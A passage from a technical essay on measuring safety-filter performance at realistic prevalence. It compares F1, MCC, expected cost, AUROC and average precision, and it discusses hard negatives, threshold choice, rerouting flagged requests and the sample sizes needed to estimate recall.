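Crall's limit keeps the number of false positives fixed as harmless items are added, so the false-positive rate goes to zero, whereas the earlier table keeps the rate fixed, so the number of false positives grows. Baygin and colleagues also keep the number fixed, in an example where a classifier has 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives.

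| True negatives | Prevalence | False-positive rate | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 100% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 83% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 48% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

MCC rises here as positives become rarer because the classifier is getting better on negatives. Almost all of the rise happens while positives are common, and going from 1,000 true negatives to 10,000 adds only 0.01. MCC's main formal advantage over F1 is that it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, so this advantage makes little difference on a test set with a realistic share of harmful items.

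Ecologists knew about this limit decades ago. They record whether each of two species is present at each of many sites, which produces the same two-by-two table, with "neither species present" in place of true negatives. They call MCC the phi coefficient and the geometric mean of precision and recall the Ochiai index. *Measures of ecological association* (Janson and Vegelius, 1981) states without proof that the phi coefficient tends to the Ochiai index as sites with neither species are added. Janson and Vegelius were looking for measures that ignore irrelevant sites, so that adding a swamp to the survey, for example, wouldn't change a comparison of two meadow flowers.

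Crall came to the question from object detection, where software draws boxes around objects in a picture. The true negatives are the boxes it rightly didn't draw, which are practically unlimited and so can't be counted. He found the limit independently in 2023 and later learned of the ecological work through a literature search with a language model. His paper also includes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After failing to write the proof alone in 2023, he produced a working version with GPT-5.1, which other people and AI systems helped him shorten from 654 lines to 66.

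### When F1 and MCC prefer different filters

F1 and MCC can rank filters differently because a gap between two numbers lowers their harmonic mean more than their geometric mean. Suppose three filters process a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Harmful items missed | False alarms | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 700 | 33 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
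| B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 520 | 520 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 100 | 2,100 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

B has the higher F1, but A has the higher MCC. The same reversal occurs when A is compared with any filter whose precision and recall are equal and lie between 0.45 and 0.52. This range is wider if the filter in A's place has a larger gap between precision and recall. For a filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, it runs from 0.18 to 0.30.

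Filter C is A with precision and recall swapped, so F1 is the same for both, and MCC differs only in the third decimal place. But A misses 70% of the harmful items and raises very few false alarms, while C misses 10% and raises more than 60 times as many false alarms. If a missed item might lead to a death and a false alarm only sends a conversation to a second check, C is far better, and if every flag closes a user's account, A probably is. The disagreement between F1 and MCC over A and B seems minor compared with the fact that both give A and C almost the same score.

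### Recomputing a score for another prevalence

Since developers often test filters on enriched collections, they need a way to work out what the scores would be at a realistic prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula. If the test set has prevalence p and the target prevalence is p₀, each false positive gets a weight of

w = p(1 − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p)]

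and precision becomes TP / (TP + w × FP). They call this calibration, a word that more often refers to the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

Suppose we test the filter from the first table on 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, and it flags 450 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Its precision on this set is 0.99. For a target prevalence of 0.1%, w is 999, so the 5 false alarms count as 4,995 and precision becomes 450 / 5,445 = 0.08. Recall is still 0.9, so F1 is 0.15, as in the first table. Recomputing MCC also requires multiplying the true negatives by 999 and putting the new counts into the usual formula. The result depends heavily on the number of false alarms, since 8 instead of 5 would have lowered precision to 0.05.

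An older method is to discard positives at random until the test set has the target prevalence, compute the score, and average it over many repeats. Siblini and colleagues compared this method with the formula at several target prevalences, using credit card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The formula gave almost the same values as the average of 1,000 random draws, without the extra computing.

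Resampling also shows how much a score varies. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, used it in a competition to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. Their test images included 23,176 without cancer and 3,232 (12%) with it. They drew cancer images at random to get one for every 100 normal images, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Several of the eleven teams' systems were good at ranking cancer images above normal ones, but most had low precision at a threshold that caught 90% of the cancers.

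The same arithmetic works on published results that include precision P, recall R and prevalence p, because the false-positive rate is Rp(1 − P) / [P(1 − p)]. Suppose a filter has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80 on OpenAI's older moderation test set, where 31% of texts are toxic. Its F1 is 0.85, which looks good, and its false-positive rate is 4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.02 and its F1 would be 0.04.

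An F1 score or MCC at one prevalence isn't enough to work out the score at another. When 0.1% of items are harmful, filters A and C both have an F1 of 0.45 and an MCC of 0.52. At a prevalence of 10%, A would have an F1 of 0.46 and an MCC of 0.53, while C would have an F1 of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.93. A gains little when harmful items become more common because it already has almost no false alarms, whereas false alarms are C's only serious weakness.

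Recomputed scores are also useful for monitoring a filter over time. Siblini and colleagues show a fraud detector whose average precision fell while fraud was also becoming rarer. You can't tell from the raw scores whether the detector got worse or the fraud rate fell. Computing every period's score at the same prevalence removes the effect of the changing fraud rate. For a system that isn't yet in use, they suggest using the lowest prevalence it's likely to encounter, which gives the worst case. Research on language models has begun to use the method. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, defines an F1 score at a fixed prevalence so that the mix of labels in its data can't affect the result.

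### How hard negatives break the calculation

All of this assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the prevalence changes. That would be true if the new data had the same kinds of harmful and harmless items, only in different proportions, but this is rarely the case with test sets for safety filters.

The main problem is hard negatives, which are harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Developers include many of them in test sets because testing a filter on recipes and holiday plans would reveal little about how well it tells harmful items from harmless ones. But hard negatives are much less common in ordinary traffic, so the false-positive rate on the test set is higher than the rate in use. If the harmless items in a test set are all easy, the measured rate is too low.

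Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful items and flags 20% of hard negatives and 0.05% of other harmless items. In real traffic, 0.1% of all items are harmful and 2% of harmless items are hard negatives. A developer who measures the false-positive rate on a test set and uses it to calculate precision in real traffic could get very different results depending on what share of the test set's harmless items are hard negatives.

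| Harmless items in the test set | Measured false-positive rate | Precision recomputed for real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Half hard negatives | 10% | 0.01 |
| Random harmless traffic | 0.45% | 0.17 |
| No hard negatives | 0.05% | 0.64 |

The formula's result is right only in the middle row. The formula corrects for the number of harmless items but can't correct for how difficult they are to classify, so its result is too low by a factor of almost 20 in the first row and too high by a factor of almost four in the last.

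The developer can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to measure the false-positive rate on a random sample of real traffic, which is almost all harmless, and use the enriched collection only for recall. The other is to measure the rate separately for hard negatives and other harmless items, then weight each by its share of real traffic. This requires a reasonable estimate of how common hard negatives are. Here the overall false-positive rate would be 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.45%.

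Recall can shift as well. A filter will have higher recall on blatant threats than on veiled ones, and people trying to get past it change their wording once they learn what it blocks. A wave of jailbreak attempts might both raise prevalence and lower recall.

Medicine has more evidence on this than content moderation, and it suggests the assumption often fails. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity was associated with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. The article also mentions an exercise test for heart disease with a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher. At a prevalence of 1%, these ratios would give a precision of 0.15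 and 0.04 respectively.

*Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* isolates the cause using two hypothetical samples of cholesterol readings. A test did worse on the sample in which most people were close to the line between normal and high. The paper notes that accuracy can be near 100% in a sample of very sick and very healthy people, even with a prevalence close to 50%. People near the line correspond to hard negatives and subtly harmful items. If filters behave like these tests, scores recomputed from a test set full of borderline items will usually understate performance on ordinary traffic, by an amount that depends on the filter.

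### Why scores from different test sets aren't comparable

Filter developers often publish F1 scores on their own test sets, and comparing these scores can be misleading. Chicco and colleagues show this with two imaginary publications. The first describes a classifier with a recall and specificity of 0.7, tested on balanced data. The second describes one with a recall and specificity of 0.8, tested on data with 5% positives.

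| Classifier | Recall and specificity | F1 as published | MCC as published | MCC on balanced data | MCC with 5% positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The second classifier is better on both classes and would score higher on either data set, but its published scores are lower. Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC for most purposes but advise against using it to compare classifiers tested on different data sets. *Never Mind the Metrics* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) draws attention to this exception, which is easy to overlook in papers whose titles promote MCC.

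A change in the test set can also hide an improvement in a single classifier. In an example from Guesné and colleagues, a chemical model is tested on 2,000 compounds, 60% of them positive, and has a recall of 0.68, a specificity of 0.85 and an MCC of 0.52. The researchers then discard the 1,000 compounds that are too unlike the model's training data for it to classify reliably. Recall rises to 0.71 and specificity to 0.89, but MCC falls to 0.38 because 90% of the remaining compounds are positive. MCC doesn't depend on which class is labelled positive, so a filter's MCC would drop in the same way if harmful items went from 40% of its test set to 10%.

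When there are several categories of harm, the precision for one category can also change when the shares of the others change, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out. If a filter sometimes labels violent threats as self-harm, adding more threats to the test set lowers its precision on self-harm, even though the self-harm items haven't changed. Averaging precision over the categories doesn't remove this effect.

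One response is to use only scores that don't depend on prevalence. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, simulated 156 data scenarios with different prevalences and compared 18 metrics on five kinds of model. AUROC varied least, both in the values it gave each model and in how it ranked them. Li concludes that metrics which change with prevalence partly measure the data instead of the model. This is a good reason to compare filters from different publications by recall and false-positive rate, or by AUROC if nothing else is available. But AUROC is a poor basis for choosing a filter, because it stays the same whether the operator has to deal with 11 false alarms per harmful item caught or 111.

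Another response is to recompute every score at the same prevalence, but someone has to choose that prevalence. Guesné and colleagues recommend 50%. That's fine for deciding whether a classifier has improved, but it hides how many flagged items are false alarms when the event is rare. The medical test from the previous section, which flagged 5,000 healthy people along with 100 sick ones, has an MCC of 0.14, but its MCC would be 0.94 if recomputed at 50%. Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a value close to the real prevalence unless there's a specific reason not to.

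The choice of metric can determine which filter ranks higher. Suppose a lenient filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, while a strict one has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

| Filter | F1 at 50% | MCC at 50% | F1 at 0.1% | MCC at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Strict | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The lenient filter scores clearly higher on both metrics when the test set is balanced, but the strict filter scores clearly higher on both when only 0.1% of items are harmful. For the same reason, a threshold that maximises F1 on balanced data will be too lenient when harmful items are rare.

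Siblini and colleagues looked for this effect in real models, using 30 models on each of more than 600 public data sets. Most of the data sets were fairly balanced, and on those the metrics ranked models similarly, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.81 between any two metrics. On the four data sets where positives made up less than 1%, many of the correlations were low. F1 and average precision, when recomputed for a prevalence of 50%, ranked the models more like AUROC than like the original F1 and average precision. Four data sets are too few to show how often the top-ranked model changes, but the shift toward AUROC is what the formulas predict, because recomputing at 50% divides the weight of each false alarm by at least 99.

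## How should the different costs of a missed harm and a false alarm enter the metric?

Choosing between a lenient filter and a strict one means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more harmful item. The formulas for F1 and MCC fix this trade-off implicitly, with weights that nobody chose. With expected cost, the developer sets the weights explicitly, and the ranking of the filters can change when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

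### Expected cost

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed harmful item cost c. For a filter with recall R and false-positive rate f at prevalence p, the average cost per item is

Expected cost = c × p(1 − R) + (1 − p) × f

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) defines expected cost more generally, with a separate cost for every combination of true class and decision. It shows that two familiar metrics are special cases. If c is 1, expected cost is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. If c is (1 − p)/p, expected cost is proportional to one minus balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy therefore weights a miss 9,999 times as heavily as a false alarm when 0.01% of items are harmful.

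The raw expected cost is hard to interpret, so Ferrer divides it by the cost of flagging nothing (cp) or flagging everything (1 − p), whichever is lower. This normalised expected cost is 0 for a perfect filter and above 1 for a filter that does worse than the better of those two policies.

Suppose two filters each process a million items, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
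| Recall | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful items missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| MCC | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Y's F1 is about eleven times X's, and its MCC is three times as high. But X catches 25 more harmful items and raises about 9,500 more false alarms, or 380 for each extra catch. So X is the better filter whenever one miss is worse than about 380 false alarms.

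| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Total cost of X | Total cost of Y | Normalised cost of X | Normalised cost of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,004 | 530 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10,499 | 3,500 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 380 | 11,899 | 11,900 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 14,999 | 30,500 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 509,999 | 3,000,500 | 0.51 | 3.0 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, both filters are worse than having no filter. Y becomes worth running when a miss is more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and X when it is more than about 105 times as bad. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, flagging everything would be better than using Y. To choose between X and Y, the developer only needs to judge whether c is above or below 380.

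With two classes and two decisions, the normalised cost has only one free parameter, cp/(1 − p), where c is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm and p is the prevalence of harmful items. The metric therefore stays the same if misses become ten times as costly and harmful items become about ten times rarer. Prevalence is an explicit input, so a developer can enter the figure for real traffic instead of the test set's.

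Medical researchers use a closely related metric called net benefit. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) recommend it for any model that will guide treatment, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Net benefit is (catches − false alarms/c) divided by the total number of items. If a miss costs 1,000 false alarms (c = 1,000), X has a net benefit of 95 − 10 = 85 catches per million items, and Y has about 69.5. Ferrer shows that net benefit is expected cost on a different scale, and prefers the normalised cost because 1 always marks the point where a filter stops being useful.

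### The costs inside F1 and MCC

Ferrer rewrites both popular metrics in terms of expected cost. For F1, the algebra takes one line. Subtracting F1 from 1 leaves (FN + FP) / (2TP + FN + FP). The top is the number of errors, and the bottom is the number of harmful items plus the number of flagged items. Dividing both by the total number of items gives

1 − F1 = (expected cost with c = 1) / (p + q)

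where q is the share of items the filter flags. For MCC, she gets

MCC = √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))] × (1 − normalised cost with c = (1 − p)/p)

The normalised cost here is (1 − R) + f, so MCC has the same built-in costs as balanced accuracy. As in the previous section, MCC equals informedness times a factor that depends on how often the filter flags items.

In the example, that factor makes MCC favour Y. The normalised cost inside MCC is lower for X (0.06, against 0.30 for Y), but X flags far more items, so its factor is 0.10, against 0.42 for Y. F1 gives both kinds of error equal cost, which already favours Y because it makes 530 errors and X makes 10,004. Dividing by p + q narrows that gap but doesn't close it.

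Ferrer objects that the share of items a filter flags is not good or bad in itself. Her tables include three classifiers that each make 90 errors on a test set of 1,000 items, 100 of them positive. If a missed harm and a false alarm have equal costs, the three are equally good.

| Missed positives | False alarms | Normalised cost, equal costs | Normalised cost, miss counted double | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
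| 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

F1 favours the classifier that flags the most items. That may be the right choice, but Ferrer argues that anyone who makes it should set a higher cost for misses. MCC favours classifiers whose errors are mostly of one kind, whichever kind that is, even on balanced data. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, a classifier that makes 250 errors split evenly between misses and false alarms has an MCC of 0.50, while one that makes 250 errors of a single kind has an MCC of 0.58.

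The factor in MCC is useful when harmful content is rare. Without it, MCC would equal informedness, which can be high even for a filter whose flags are nearly all wrong. The factor lowers such a filter's score, but by an amount unrelated to the consequences of its errors. Ferrer again argues in a later paper, *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025), that expected cost is better than F-scores and MCC for any application.

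### The case for a single score

The main reply is that the costs are often unknown. Researchers who publish a guard model can't tell whether its users will block flagged prompts, log them or send them to a human. A developer who is free to set c can also pick the value that makes its own filter look best. A standard score avoids both problems. Supporters of MCC can also point out that a high MCC guarantees that all four basic rates are high.

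That guarantee is weak at realistic prevalences, because the minimum it sets for each rate, MCC squared, is only 0.01 for X and 0.09 for Y. A standard score also involves a choice of costs, which its formula fixes. Researchers could just as well agree to report normalised expected cost at, say, c = 10, 100 and 1,000. This would stop developers from picking a flattering value of c and would show readers where the ranking of two filters changes.

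Uncertainty about costs is also easier to handle than the reply suggests. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed probability thresholds from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. A model that is better over that whole range is better for all of these clinicians. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* averages the expected cost over a probability distribution of possible costs. For some distributions, this average is a familiar training objective, such as squared error.

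A single score is easiest to justify in research that compares a new method with an old one, with no particular application in mind. It's a poor basis for deciding which filter to run on real traffic.

### The threshold each metric favours

Suppose the classifier's scores are calibrated, so that 10% of the items it scores at 0.1 are harmful. Passing an item with probability s of being harmful costs cs on average, and flagging it costs 1 − s. Flagging is cheaper when

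s ≥ 1 / (1 + c)

The threshold is 10% if a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, and 0.26% if it is as bad as 380. Neither threshold depends on the prevalence or on how good the classifier is.

F1 has no such fixed threshold. It equals 2TP / (H + M), where H is the number of harmful items and M the number flagged. If a few more items are flagged and a share s of them are harmful, each adds an average of 2s to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if s is greater than half the current F1. The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half of the best achievable F1, so it can never be above 0.5. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this result.

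The same reasoning works for MCC when harmful items are rare, because MCC is then close to TP / √(HM). Flagging one more item increases TP by a relative s/TP on average and √M by a relative 1/(2M). MCC therefore improves if s is greater than TP/(2M), which is half the precision. The threshold that maximises MCC is thus half the precision at that threshold.

These rules show how many false alarms each metric would trade for one more catch at a given operating point.

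| | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Half of F1 | 0.009 | 0.104 |
| False alarms F1 trades for one catch | 106 | 9 |
| Half of precision | 0.005 | 0.061 |
| False alarms MCC trades for one catch | 212 | 15 |

Under F1, one miss counts as much as 106 false alarms for filter X and 9 for filter Y, although a missed item does the same harm in both cases. A developer who considers a miss as bad as several hundred false alarms, and tunes a filter for F1 near Y's operating point, will set the threshold far too high.

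Lipton and colleagues point out two odd results of tuning for F1. First, the decision about an item depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being positive gets flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but not if all the others have a 50% chance, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. Second, a classifier with no information should flag everything. The team saw the practical risk in a task with 26,853 subject labels for medical articles, scored by average F1 over all labels. If a classifier lost the features it needed for a rare label, tuning for F1 would make it apply that label very often. A safety filter tuned separately for F1 in each category of harm could also flag very often in the categories where it is weakest.

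Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and found that only F1 failed both of their main tests. The first is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. The second is that it should either measure statistical performance alone or include the costs of errors correctly. F1 fails the first test because someone can raise a model's score by distorting its probabilities until the chosen threshold falls at half the best F1.

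### Why the best threshold can rise as harm becomes rarer

The best achievable F1 falls as content gets rarer, so setting the threshold at half the best F1 implies a lower threshold for rarer content. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, found what looks like the opposite. He drew scores for positive and negative items from two fixed distributions and reduced the prevalence from 1% to one in a million. When the distributions overlapped moderately, the threshold with the highest F1 rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99, and the threshold with the highest MCC changed almost identically.

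The two results are compatible because his scores keep the same distributions at every prevalence, so they can't be calibrated probabilities at every prevalence. An item that scores 0.8 is much less likely to be harmful when one item in a million is harmful than when one in a hundred is. The table gives exact values for his moderate case, in which positive scores follow a Beta(5, 3) distribution and negative scores a Beta(2, 8). Each cell gives the best score threshold, followed by the probability of harm at that score.

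| Prevalence | Highest F1 | Highest MCC | Lowest expected cost, c = 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 (30%) | 0.63 (36%) | 0.31 (0.26%) |
| 0.01% | 0.78 (12%) | 0.82 (28%) | 0.59 (0.26%) |
| 0.0001% | 0.87 (3%) | 0.92 (23%) | 0.80 (0.26%) |

For F1 and MCC, the score threshold rises while the corresponding probability falls. The score threshold also rises in the last column, where the costs never change. Requiring a higher score is correct when a given score has become weaker evidence, so the rise alone doesn't show the structural defect that Nikolopoulos attributes to these metrics.

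Some of the movement he reports is also noise. Balanced accuracy has the same best threshold at every prevalence, about 0.39 here, yet in his simulations that threshold ranged from 0.24 to 0.60. The samples at the lowest prevalences had only 20 positive items. Separately, his proof that the F1 threshold must approach 1 uses a formula for F1 that leaves out missed items, so a filter with one catch, no false alarms and a thousand misses would get a perfect score.

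Nikolopoulos proposes a replacement,

M = R / (αf + 1 − α)

where an institution chooses α, between 0 and 1, to express how much it minds false alarms. Prevalence doesn't appear, so the best score threshold stays the same however rare the event is. The metric prefers X to Y unless α is above about 0.97, and would do so whether one item in a hundred or one in a million were harmful.

He acknowledges that a moving threshold would be right if costs were fixed, and justifies the metric by assuming that the cost of a miss is proportional to 1/p. With α = 0.5, at X's operating point, the metric gives a miss the same weight as about 105 false alarms when 1% of items are harmful and about 10,600 when 0.01% are. Rare kinds of harm are often more serious than common ones, so the assumption has some appeal when comparing bioweapons with insults. It makes little sense within one category, because an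 answer that gets through doesn't become twice as dangerous when half as many people ask for bomb instructions.

His application to consumer loans shows the assumption's effect. When a missed default costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the ordinary rule gives a probability threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. His metric, set up for the same costs, gave a threshold of about 1%. The loss he used to set it up leaves out class sizes, so it weights missed defaults far more heavily than the stated costs would. A developer who believes that rarer harms are worse can enter a larger c for them in the expected cost.

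### Limits on false alarms and on review

Developers who don't want to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can fix the false-positive rate instead. They choose a rate, such as 0.1%, set each filter's threshold to reach it on harmless items, and compare recall. Neither number depends on prevalence, and the comparison is easy to explain. It also removes differences that come only from where each developer set the threshold. X and Y could be the same classifier at two thresholds, in which case their recall would match at the same false-positive rate.

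Choosing the limit still involves a judgement about costs. If harmful items become 100 times rarer and the limit stays the same, the operator accepts about 100 times as many false alarms for each catch. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums for recall or specificity because the same minimum can imply very different trade-offs in different settings. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead limits the share of flags that are false. A limit of 90% would permit Y, where 88% of flags are false, but not X, where 99% are.

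A limit based on how many items people can review is better justified. Suppose a team can review 1,000 of every million items. Y flags 570, so the team can review them all and see the 70 that are harmful. X flags 10,094, and a random 1,000 of those would contain about 9 harmful items. If X also provides scores, the team can review its 1,000 highest-scoring items and count how many are harmful.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends precision or recall among the top K items when the number of flags is fixed, as it is here. Each additional harmful item caught then means one fewer false alarm and one fewer miss, so precision, recall, F1, MCC and expected cost all rank the filters in the same order, by the number of harmful items among the K.

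### What AUROC and average precision add and hide

AUROC and average precision need no threshold, so they are useful for comparing classifiers in development. Many researchers believe that average precision is better for rare classes. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), for instance, warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because a low false-positive rate may still mean many false alarms.

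*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this. It shows that both metrics can be computed by placing the threshold at the score of each harmful item in turn. AUROC is one minus the average false-positive rate at those thresholds. Average precision also averages over those thresholds, but first divides each false-positive rate by the share of all items that score above the threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking, where that share is small, count for much more.

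In a ranking of 1,000 items, 10 of them harmful, moving the highest-ranked harmful item from second to first raises average precision by 0.05. Moving the lowest-ranked harmful item from 500th to 499th, past a harmless item, raises it by 0.000004. Either move raises AUROC by 0.0001. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter rather than on how rare the positive class is. They recommend AUROC when misses are very serious or when nobody knows how people will use the classifier, and average precision when false alarms are the more serious error.

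Two hypothetical classifiers each score a million items, 100 of them harmful. The first catches 80% of the harmful items at a false-positive rate of 0.1% but ranks the remaining items no better than chance. The second catches 10% of the harmful items at that same false-positive rate, and its recall rises linearly to 100% at a false-positive rate of 10%.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
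|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average precision | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 10% | 0.82 | 1.00 |

In this comparison, the classifier with the higher average precision is better for a filter that must produce few false alarms. The one with the higher AUROC is better if a miss is worse than about 5,000 false alarms. Most filters run at low false-positive rates, where average precision is more relevant than AUROC, but recall at the intended false-positive rate is a more direct basis for choosing a classifier.

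McDermott and colleagues also warn that average precision favours improvements for groups in which positives are common. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. Choosing models by average precision improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, and in one version of the simulation it made the ranking worse in the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real data sets, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar rates of positives and stronger when the rates differed more. For a safety filter, the groups could be languages or kinds of harm, so a developer who tunes for average precision over all harmful content might improve the filter on common insults while neglecting rare weapons requests.

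The team found 424 papers that repeated the claim about rare classes, 167 of them without a citation. Other researchers are divided. Van Calster and colleagues agree that there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading, but add that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. By contrast, *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric* studied models that predict where rare species live and found that average precision was a useful guide to which models would help people find new populations, while AUROC changed when the researchers extended the map. A filter's AUROC can similarly rise when its developer adds obviously harmless text to the test set. *Resolving Power*, a simulation study, found that AUROC was generally better at telling similar classifiers apart, given the sampling noise in each metric, but that average precision was better for choosing among very good ones.

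Baygin and colleagues also mention the statistician David Hand's objection that AUROC implicitly uses different error costs for different classifiers. F1 and MCC do this too, as the exchange rates for X and Y show.

### What a false alarm costs depends on what happens next

A refusal, a delay and a slightly weaker answer are very different outcomes for a person with a harmless request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a filter whose false alarms have an unusually mild outcome. When classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the system tells the user. Anthropic considers this far better for the user than a refusal. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and at launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

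A filter like that could have a very low F1 and still be a sensible choice. If 1 session in 1,000 were harmful and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, even a filter with perfect recall would have a precision of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.04.

Rerouting a harmful request may also prevent less harm than refusing it, since the weaker model may still give the user some help. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a harmful request is as bad as wrongly refusing 200 harmless ones, that rerouting a harmless request is a fifth as bad as refusing it, and that rerouting a harmful request still allows a tenth of the harm of missing it.

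| Action on flagged items | Total cost of X | Total cost of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10,999 | 6,500 |
| Reroute to a weaker model | 4,900 | 7,500 |

Y is better if the system refuses flagged requests, and X is better if it reroutes them. Neither filter's F1 or MCC has changed.

The system could also use both rerouting and refusal. With calibrated probabilities and the same costs, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to answer normally below a 0.1% chance of harm, reroute between 0.1% and 3.8%, and refuse above that. Expected cost can score this policy without modification because Ferrer's definition allows more decisions than classes, whereas F1 and the two-class MCC allow only two decisions. Her example is a doctor who can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

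With human review, the main effect of a flag is to take up a reviewer's time, whether or not the flag is correct. At one minute per flag, reviewing X's flags would take 168 hours per million items classified, and reviewing Y's would take 9.5. If the reviewer decides before anything happens to the user, a false alarm may only delay the user briefly. If the system blocks first and reviews later, a false alarm also subjects the user to the block.

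A missed harm can also do more damage in some subjects than in others, and Anthropic set its filters accordingly. It launched Fable 5 with filters that sent almost all biology requests to the weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. For cybersecurity, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers still flag. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary coding work.

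Accepting more false alarms is one way to miss less harmful content, but a better classifier can reduce either kind of error without increasing the other. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but published no recall for either version. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how much of the reduction in false alarms came from accepting more misses.

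## How many labelled examples, and how accurate, does a trustworthy estimate need?

Measuring recall requires harmful examples, which are rare in random traffic. If 0.1% of items are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 harmful ones. A filter that catches 9 of them has a measured recall of 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.998. Labelling mistakes can distort the result even more than small samples do. At the same prevalence, if annotators wrongly label one in 200 harmless items as harmful, a perfect filter will appear to miss most of the harmful items.

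### Counting the harmful items, not the sample

How precisely a test set estimates recall depends only on the number of harmful items in it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates how many are needed for a 95% interval of a given width. The last column converts the figures for ±0.05 into random sample sizes.

| True recall | Harmful items for ±0.10 | For ±0.05 | For ±0.025 | Random items for ±0.05 at 0.1% prevalence |
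|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 | 245,000 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 | 145,000 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 | 93,000 |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many items. For precision, the same table applies to the number of flagged items.

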